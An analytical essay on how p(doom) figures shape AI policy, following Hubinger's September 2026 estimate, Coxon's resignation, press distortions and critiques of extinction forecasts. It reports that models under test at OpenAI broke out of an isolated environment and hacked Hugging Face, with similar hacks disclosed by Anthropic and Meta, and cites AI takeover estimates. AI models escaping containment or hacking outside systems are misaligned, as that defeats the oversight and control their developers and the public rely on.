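Bengio was more guarded with Canadian legislators, as he had been with American ones. He told a committee of the House of Commons that "nobody has a crystal ball", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that researchers disagree about which scenarios are likely, and that some scenarios are fantastically good and others terrible. He said governments should pay for research to "see through this fog" while making sure to avoid the catastrophic cases.

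### What a law needs instead

No law seems to be based on anyone's p(doom), and official language about the danger can be very strong without giving a probability. MIRI quotes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, in which the company warned that loss of control "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". "Could" means only that this is possible, so a reader who puts the chance at 1% can accept the warning as easily as one who puts it at 50%.

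The rules that worried experts proposed to Schumer's forum depend on things an inspector can check. Bengio and Russell wanted developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do with medicines. Bourgon wanted a registry of advanced AI chips. President Biden's executive order on AI, then a few weeks old, required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio thought computing power was a reasonable stand-in for danger. Ng compared this approach to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though the same motor can drive a blender or a weapon.

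These rules still need the danger to be more than negligible, because they cost money and slow down useful products. If Ng's one in ten million were right, the expected number of deaths from his scenario would be

8 billion × 0.0000001 = 800

over a century, or about eight a year worldwide. Hardly anyone would license an entire industry to prevent that. At 1% the same sum gives 80 million deaths, and the case for strict rules is strong. Whether the true figure is 10% or 20% matters much less to a legislator than whether it is closer to 1% or to one in ten million.

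A legislator also has to know how much a particular law would help, and a single p(doom) conceals this. Suppose a senator puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% without a new law and 10% with it, and thinks the bill has an even chance of passing. Her p(doom) is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15,

the same as Khan's. The reason to vote for the bill is the ten-point difference, which nobody could recover from the 15%. A colleague who is also at 15%, but thinks the bill would change nothing, should vote against it.

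MIRI's figure of over 90% is more useful in this respect than most, because it gives the odds of catastrophe if governments do too little. To judge MIRI's proposals, a senator would also need to know how far its researchers think the odds would fall if governments adopted them.

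## One post followed step by step: the 10% of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was answering a colleague who had just resigned. Within three days his figure had appeared in headlines from California to India, and dozens of members of Congress were calling for action on AI. The figure probably contributed less to those calls than its spread suggests.

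### Three claims in one evening

The colleague was Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) embedded both men's posts. According to the posts' identification numbers, which X bases partly on the time of posting, Coxon announced his resignation at 5:04 p.m. in San Francisco and Hubinger replied 83 minutes later. It was already 9 September in London, which is why some accounts give that date.

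Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Most outlets quoted a later remark in his thread, that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out everyone "by the end of the decade". He said that senior people speak more mildly to the press than in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake.

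He gave no probability. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he put no odds on that either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview from the day after he resigned, he called the word doom "kind of silly".

Hubinger began his reply with "Jacob is correct here" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He then said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

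Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that he and his colleagues thought extinction was possible, but "I personally" when he gave the 10%, so he offered that estimate only as his own.

International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes his follow-up, in which he said that current models pose "low" risk. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, so his estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

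Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, also posted that night, in a personal capacity. The three men were making different claims:

| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Period | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None, only "could" | By the end of the decade | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | The next decade | His own |
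| Marks | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None, only "could" | "The next few years" | "AI developers" |

Most of the reporting errors that followed came from combining one man's number with another man's date or name.

### What the headlines kept

Fox Business published McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, by 9 a.m. in New York, less than twelve hours after Hubinger's reply. CBS News, Tom's Hardware and Maxwell's site SFist also used the figure in their headlines. *Why are companies unable to do anything*, in the British Asian newspaper Eastern Eye, used Hubinger's words but not his number.

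| Headline | Whose claim | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | An Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | Missing |
| Tom's Hardware | An Anthropic safety researcher | More than 10% | 10 years |
| Maxwell | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | 10 years |
| McGreevy, above the article | An Anthropic researcher | Over 10% | Next decade |
| McGreevy, page title in browsers | A "senior Anthropic official" | Greater than 10% | Missing |
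| Eastern Eye | "Companies", which know it | Missing | Next decade |

None of these headlines includes the word "personally", but "researcher says" has much the same effect because it tells readers that one employee is speaking. The Fox Business page title lacks even that signal, because its "official" *admits* that the risk is above 10%. People admit facts, often ones they wanted to hide, so a reader could easily think Anthropic had calculated the risk and kept quiet about it. Eastern Eye's headline describes companies as "knowing" that AI could kill everyone within a decade, although the article correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger himself.

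Maxwell dropped "more than", which turned a lower limit into an estimate. Someone whose estimate was 12% or 60% could have written ">10%". Hubinger probably meant something not far above 10%, since people who believe 60% usually say so, but he didn't write that. Later that month, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's threshold, and Hinton also answered 10% without a qualifier.

Maxwell's opening sentence also gives the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not attach. If Hubinger's figure already allows for Anthropic "trying its best", his estimate without safeguards would presumably be higher, so the added condition makes him sound less worried than he is.

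Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper, was among the most careful. It told readers that the figure was Hubinger's own view and not Anthropic's official estimate, that he rated today's models as low-risk, and that no hard data supported the warnings. But it also put a tidied version of his sentence in quotation marks, then quoted his actual words in the next paragraph. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) avoided these problems by basing its headline only on the resignation.

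### How the dates and names got mixed up

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's timeframe, but Hubinger's runs to 2036 and Marks's "next few years" has no clear end. Axios quoted all three posts directly below, so anyone who read on could see the difference.

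The summary above the L.A. Times article went further, shortening Hubinger's ten years to "this decade" and crediting the estimate to several people, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". Nobody had made the resulting forecast, which combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline.

The change of date makes the warning a good deal worse. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over the four years or so left in the decade would grow to

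1 − 0.9^(10/4) ≈ 23%

over ten years, more than twice Hubinger's threshold. The exaggeration is larger still if he expects most of the danger to come later in the ten years, once somebody has built superintelligence.

An International Business Times headline said that an Anthropic researcher had warned AI could cause extinction "By 2030". The headline doesn't repeat the same error, because it refers to Coxon, and "by 2030" is a fair version of "by the end of the decade". The article also gives Hubinger's ten years correctly. It would mislead only readers who already had the 10% in mind and attached the 2030 date to it.

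Some reports attributed Hubinger's timeframe to Coxon. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) had "Jacob Coxton" claiming that developers think AI could kill everyone within a decade. By early December L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, also attributed the number to him, reporting that he had been convinced of a 10% probability that AI would kill all humans within ten years and that he was referring to p(doom). Coxon had given no percentage, and he disliked the term.

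People probably mixed up the two men because the story was about Coxon. He had resigned over his beliefs, while Hubinger had replied to a post, so anyone who half-remembers "the Anthropic man who said 10%" will probably think of Coxon. Forgetting who said what after three months is a less likely reason, because the same confusion seems to have occurred in September's PBS interview.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, though most people would expect the monitor to cover things that AI systems have done. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), mentions that Anthropic has no clear solution to alignment but leaves out the 10%.

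### The reaction in Washington

Most of the political response came on Wednesday 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up". *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

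Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Solender, the Hindustan Times, International Business Times and The Indian Express quoted lawmakers on the subject, none of whom repeated Hubinger's 10%. Solender quoted Hubinger but left out his number, and the Hindustan Times article didn't mention him. The only percentage any of these lawmakers gave was Musk's 10 to 20%, when Cruz retold his podcast story. Cruz also said he had read Coxon's "whole tweet thread".

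Politicians can use a warning more freely when it has no number. Kelly doesn't have to say whether he thinks 10% is too high, or explain what "within the next decade" means for a bill. Politicians may also have found a man giving up his job easier to talk about than a probability.

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that this was the first time most politicians had actually heard from a researcher. Researchers had warned Congress before, when Bengio and Russell gave written warnings to Schumer's forum almost three years earlier. But that forum met behind closed doors and few senators attended, so Silverman may be right about most members.

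Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers for the hour: Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. All three speakers were already worried about AI, so senators would have had to hear the opposing case elsewhere.

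Others rejected the warning. On Thursday 10 September Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, but was concerned about losing to China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to the Korea Daily, which cites Bloomberg. Michael thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. He wasn't a neutral judge of Anthropic, though, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and his department was moving the last of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

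Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff". But on social media he and Sacks, who was by then advising the White House again, shared posts with questions about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

The doubters included the senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender anonymously that "I think he's wrong", and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Isaac King feared this reaction when he advised campaigners to stop using p(doom), although the prediction that provoked it here did not include a percentage.

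### The hacks and the resignation

The argument was already under way when Coxon posted. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in an isolated environment had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacks by their own systems. More than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter that month asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

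So a good many of the proposals that politicians promoted after 8 September were older than Coxon's thread:

| Proposal or inquiry | Before 8 September | In the days after |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | Introduced in July, after the Hugging Face hack | Ted Lieu, one of its authors, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing it |
| Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Thune said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks" | Klobuchar and Cruz said they hoped it would gain support |
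| A House select committee on AI | Lieu and a colleague raised it with their leader the week before | Ruben Gallego proposed a similar committee in the Senate |
| A pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders asked AI companies for a pause in August | Sanders promoted a bill |
| California's rules for AI auditors | Presumably already through the legislature | The governor signed them on 9 September |
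| Senate inquiries into OpenAI | The hack had been public since July | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about it |

The hacks explain much of what these proposals contain. Kill switches and outside audits are ways to deal with systems that break out of their test environments. Sanders said his briefing would cover the recent incident as well as the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

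The hacks explain the timing less well. OpenAI's disclosure was about seven weeks old on 8 September, and dozens of members spoke out within about three days of Coxon's post. A steady response to the hacks would have been more spread out. Coxon and the colleagues who backed him probably account for much of the sudden rise, but OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for "extreme caution" on 6 September, and the company was pushing that week for mandatory national safety rules.

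One could test this by counting every public statement on AI risk by members of Congress from June to October and noting whether each cited the hacks, Coxon or Hubinger's estimate. If the hacks were the main cause, the count should already have been rising in August. The test couldn't fully separate the causes, though, because Coxon told Axios that the danger was evident in the recent hacks.

The statements led to little legislation that autumn. The House had four working days left before the November midterm elections. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. The Journal reported little indication that Congress would pass the first federal law on AI models.

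In November, requirements for independent audits were still taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and "congressional wrangling", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Companies still decided how much outside evaluators could see.

That limited an attempt to check the trend Hubinger was most worried about. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. A sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Outsiders could read the estimate but still couldn't check it, and the report didn't convert it into a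 probability of extinction.

### Why this figure and not a higher one

Hubinger's 10% was low for a published p(doom). Hendrycks had said above 80% in 2023, Yampolskiy had said 99.999999% in 2024, and Hubinger's chief executive had given 25% for things going "really, really badly" in 2025. Any explanation of why the lower number got more attention is interpretation, because nobody can test how much it would have received without that September's hacks and resignation.

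Hubinger's 10% figure seems to have spread largely because it was attached to the story of Coxon's resignation. Coxon's post, which gave no percentage, had over 115 million views by the next day and over 150 million by the day after, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's had more than 10 million, according to a BBC figure repeated by International Business Times Australia. X counts each showing of a post as a view, so these aren't numbers of people, but Coxon's post was shown many times as often as Hubinger's.

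Coxon was also hard to accuse of advertising. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held OpenAI shares, but he had criticised that company as well.

But other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Jan Leike, whose post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril" and had about a million views in 48 hours. Sharma is the more useful comparison because he had led a safety team at the same company and resigned only seven months before Coxon. Coxon was less senior and had worked there for only four months, so something else must have changed between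 February and September to explain the larger audience.

Lichtenberg's explanation is the public mood. Polls showed most Americans turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing. This may have made people more willing to believe the worst about AI companies. But 77% in the same survey were worried about electricity prices, and people can object to higher power bills without thinking about extinction.

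The hacks seem a better explanation, since they bear directly on Coxon's warning. In February a listener had to imagine an AI system escaping its makers' control, but by September three companies had disclosed that their systems had carried out hacks. The disclosures don't make extinction likely, but they made a warning about losing control sound less far-fetched.

Hubinger was still working at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, when he said the company had no plan to solve the problem his team works on. In the critical essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", but she also pleaded with investors to stay away from a company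 that talks like this, a reaction that a marketing department would be unlikely to seek.

Amodei is Hubinger's boss, but his 25% caused much less stir, so seniority alone can't explain the reaction to Hubinger. Hubinger named a specific outcome, "kill all humans", and a period in which most readers expect to be alive, while Amodei's "really, really badly" left people to guess how bad things might get and when.

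The modest number may even have helped the post spread. Ten percent sounds like the estimate of someone who has considered that he might be wrong, while most people can dismiss a man who is 99.999999% sure of anything. A 10% risk is still far higher than people would accept from a bridge.

Chance probably also played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. An early boost from one large account can start a cascade whether or not the claim is true, so Coxon's 150 million views are not evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

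Paul Christiano, who had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave warnings in November that were as grave as Hubinger's and more urgent. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he describes a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of a takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

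That coin flip isn't clearly a rise. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, but said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. The change seems to be in how soon he expects the danger. If a high number and a short horizon were enough to make a warning spread, his should have spread further than Hubinger's. It seems to have reached a far smaller audience than Coxon's, perhaps because the midterm elections filled the news that month and he hadn't quit a job to deliver it.

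## The charge that the numbers are invented, and the replies

Many people who heard Hubinger's 10% wanted to know where he had got it. Other critics had already answered figures like his with a joke. Grady Booch's comparison with all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner is, unlike most p(doom) estimates, easy to calculate. A room of 30 cubic metres holds about 1.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that they are all in one particular eighth of the room is

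(1/8)^(1.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−1.4 × 10²⁶),

which is a decimal point followed by about 140 million billion billion zeros. Booch was presumably expressing contempt, since taken literally his figure makes Yampolskiy's 99.999999% look modest.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, puts his p(doom) at 0%. A Cosmos Institute essay calls this a logical impossibility, because nobody can rule out something that has never happened under conditions nobody has tested. That is too strong, since the rules of subjective probability allow a zero, though no evidence could then change Andreessen's mind. The objection is also odd because the essay mainly argues that a p(doom) can't be wrong.

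Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines AI researchers announcing "I'm an under 10% guy" or "I'm a 50+ guy!", with a few choosing 27% to be cheeky. The writer compares this to a late-night dorm-room bullshit session, but warns left-leaning critics not to dismiss the fear itself as one more attempt by AI companies to scare people.

The jokes combine several complaints that need different answers. A number can have no method behind it, be impossible to test, mislead the public or serve somebody's business interests, and it can have one of these faults without the others.

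### No method behind the number

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the fullest argument that nobody has a sound way to produce these figures. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor was his doctoral student. They reposted the essay in October 2026 because p(doom) was influencing politics more than ever, and wrote in a new preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

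Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using p(doom). If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes the people it restricts a reason they could accept. A forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't such a reason unless the forecaster can explain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

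One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. There is no single correct group of similar drivers, but the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny probability of extinction, but that this figure would apply to today's technology, not the kind people are worried about.

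A year before the essay, Freitas Groff (2023) had made a serious attempt at this in *AI Reference Classes*. His starting probability of extinction by AI before 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. He concluded that past cases give a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most don't support odds of doom above 50%. The method does produce estimates, but the top of his range is about 1,700 times the bottom, compared with the insurer's 20%.

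A forecaster can also start from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has comparable physics for AI. A reader of the essay added that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids as if people did nothing about it, but there would be no AI if people did nothing. A forecaster also can't easily imagine AI without safety work, because companies want controllable products anyway.

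Some forecasters have built models regardless. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, then warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain. An invented case shows why. If nine out of ten plausible sets of assumptions give a risk of 0.1% and the tenth gives 15%, the average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 15% ≈ 1.6%,

which isn't close to the answer from any of the ten. Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

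That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, and then gave these probabilities of extinction by AI before 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
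| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

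A forecaster who can't explain a number might still ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event odds of one in a hundred. If they forecast separate sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

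This goes too far. The totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck swamps the small difference in skill. A fairer test would give both of them the same questions, and only ones where the true probability is below 1%, since they agree on everything else. Under the first scoring rule, the better forecaster's average lead would be about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For a 95% chance of being ahead she would need

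(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080 questions.

Somebody could run a tournament of that size, and it would show who exaggerates rare risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that skill at forecasting earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to superintelligence. That objection is the better one, and it doesn't depend on the hundred million figure.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit that there are reasons forecasters might guess too low, but leave these out because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

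Narayanan and Kapoor's last complaint is that experts express a vague fear as a number, which politicians then treat as a vague feeling again. Lina Khan, for example, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject all forecasting. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel on AI progress, and both think forecasts of milestones, such as effects on jobs, can help governments because forecasters can build up a record. They still check how a question defines its milestone. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by results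 in graduate exams.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a Doom Debates episode about the essay, Liron Shapira accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This mostly fails to address the essay's argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that these particular probabilities are unreliable. Hickman, who works for Metaculus but was giving her own view, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stated probabilities make people accountable, since others can track who keeps being right about AI progress. Her reply is a good argument for forecasting milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor already support.

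The reply they take most seriously predates their essay. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the alternative to a number is a vaguer word. "Very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require new physics. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. He regards a percentage as the result of someone's reasoning, however weak, so guessing 1% doesn't imply more evidence than saying "I don't know, seems unlikely".

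Alexander is right that banning percentages wouldn't improve anyone's reasoning and would only make the conclusion less clear. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether the reasoning is good enough to justify a law, and stating the conclusion more clearly doesn't answer that.

### A claim that nobody can test

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove a prediction of extinction. She told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that science requires falsifiable claims "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the RAND Corporation, says in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that these forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events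 would lead to everyone's death.

The lack of detail bothers specialists most. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a virus is nothing like asking a chatbot for a design, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. Nate Soares replied that the details are irrelevant, since a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine.

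Soares has a point, because people can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing any of the moves in advance. But the beginner is sure because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and there is no such record for a superintelligence. Soares's answer also makes his prediction harder to test, which was Khlaaf's complaint.

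A Cosmos Institute essay proposes asking whether evidence could correct a number. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that Covid killed 10% of the people it infected, when the true figure was nearer 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the mistake. A p(doom) of 30% can't be corrected this way, because it is consistent with AI going well or badly, and if AI goes badly the forecaster will probably be dead. The essay also imagines a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which nobody would call a reasonable difference of opinion.

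Some p(doom)s are more testable than this suggests, because events can count against them without refuting them outright. Suppose everyone is still alive in late 2036. Compared with a sceptic who had given extinction a 0.01% chance by then, the people who gave higher figures would have lost credibility by these factors:

| Stated chance of extinction by 2036 | How much likelier survival was on the sceptic's view |
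|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 times |

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore nearly refute the most extreme estimate but provide almost no evidence about Hubinger's. Such evidence can also only count against high estimates, because nobody would be around to record a catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute's objection is strongest against moderate figures, which also sound the most sensible.

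Alexander defends such numbers by pointing to the record of professional forecasters. When Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, gives one-off political events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader would make more money by using the team's numbers than by guessing. If somebody insists on metaphysical grounds that these aren't real probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in exactly the same way. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

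The Cosmos Institute answers that forecasters earn such a record on questions that settle quickly and resemble earlier ones, so it doesn't show that their p(doom) is reliable. It also says that Alexander can't treat 20% as both a rough heuristic and a serious input. In its view, people should stop multiplying a rough heuristic by billions of lives to decide how to spend money, and a serious input should meet the standard for one. Alexander concedes part of this when he says that people should treat probabilities about AI as less firm than those about Mars or impeachment.

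Scott Alexander's case is weaker when he says that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability* calls his use of 50% insane. A person with no knowledge would have to give 50% each to AI killing everyone, AI ruling over the survivors and AI doing neither, which adds up to 150%. But Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he immediately adds that everyone does know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

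The Cosmos Institute would rather have researchers make claims that can fail, for example that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour. It notes that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. But they still have to decide how much to pay, and refusing to name a probability hides a judgement without avoiding it. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above

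$10 billion / (0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million) = 1 in 80,000.

A minister who rejects the programme and says nobody can know the odds is acting as if they were below 1 in 80,000, or as if the programme wouldn't work.

### Percentages that sound like expertise

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, responded to Hubinger's post with *The contagion of fear*. According to Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Cantrill argued that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear this way. Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, agrees. He thinks the number misleads people because when the public and journalists hear "10%" from somebody who leads alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate like those epidemiologists gave during Covid. Hubinger, who graduated in 2019, had no earlier extinctions to study in the way that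 epidemiologists had studied earlier outbreaks.

Gold thinks AI poses serious risks and that people should describe how things could go wrong, without attaching what he calls a made-up probability.

His point about Hubinger's age is weak, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and called the same figure reasonable. The deeper problem, which applies to Hinton too, is that knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on how a species dies out. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who helps set the Doomsday Clock, told CNN that "precious few" AI people know anything about nuclear weapons, which feature in many accounts of how AI might kill everyone.

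The Washington Post made a similar argument in a September 2026 editorial quoted by The Week, saying that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and can't say how society will adapt. The Post called for "humility and patience" and worried that Congress would overregulate. The Week pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument applies equally to people who expect things to turn out fine, since they can't know that patience is safe either.

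Alexander would say that an expert's number was never meant to replace an argument. He takes a mention of Bengio's 20% as a reference to Bengio's reasons, just as "climatologists believe global warming is real" refers to their papers. This is fair as long as people look up the reasons. Citing experts works better for the climate, though, because climatologists largely agree. Someone who wants to defer to AI experts must first choose between Bengio and LeCun, which requires doing most of the thinking themselves.

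Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also blames the listeners, citing Derbyshire's stunned "Wow" on *Newsnight*. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The magazine argues that interviewers treat anyone from the industry as an authority, whether that person predicts paradise or extinction, but label outside critics as sceptics.

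The claim that percentages spread fear is harder to support. Coxon's post, which had no percentage, spread much further than Hubinger's. Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, but that complaint was about Coxon's warning, so a percentage can't have been the cause. A number may even make people less deferential if its author explains the reasoning behind it. Katja Grace described her talk *Will AI end everything?* as mostly a guide to how she thinks about the question, and the most common reaction to it was that people felt able to think about the question for themselves.

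### The marketing charge

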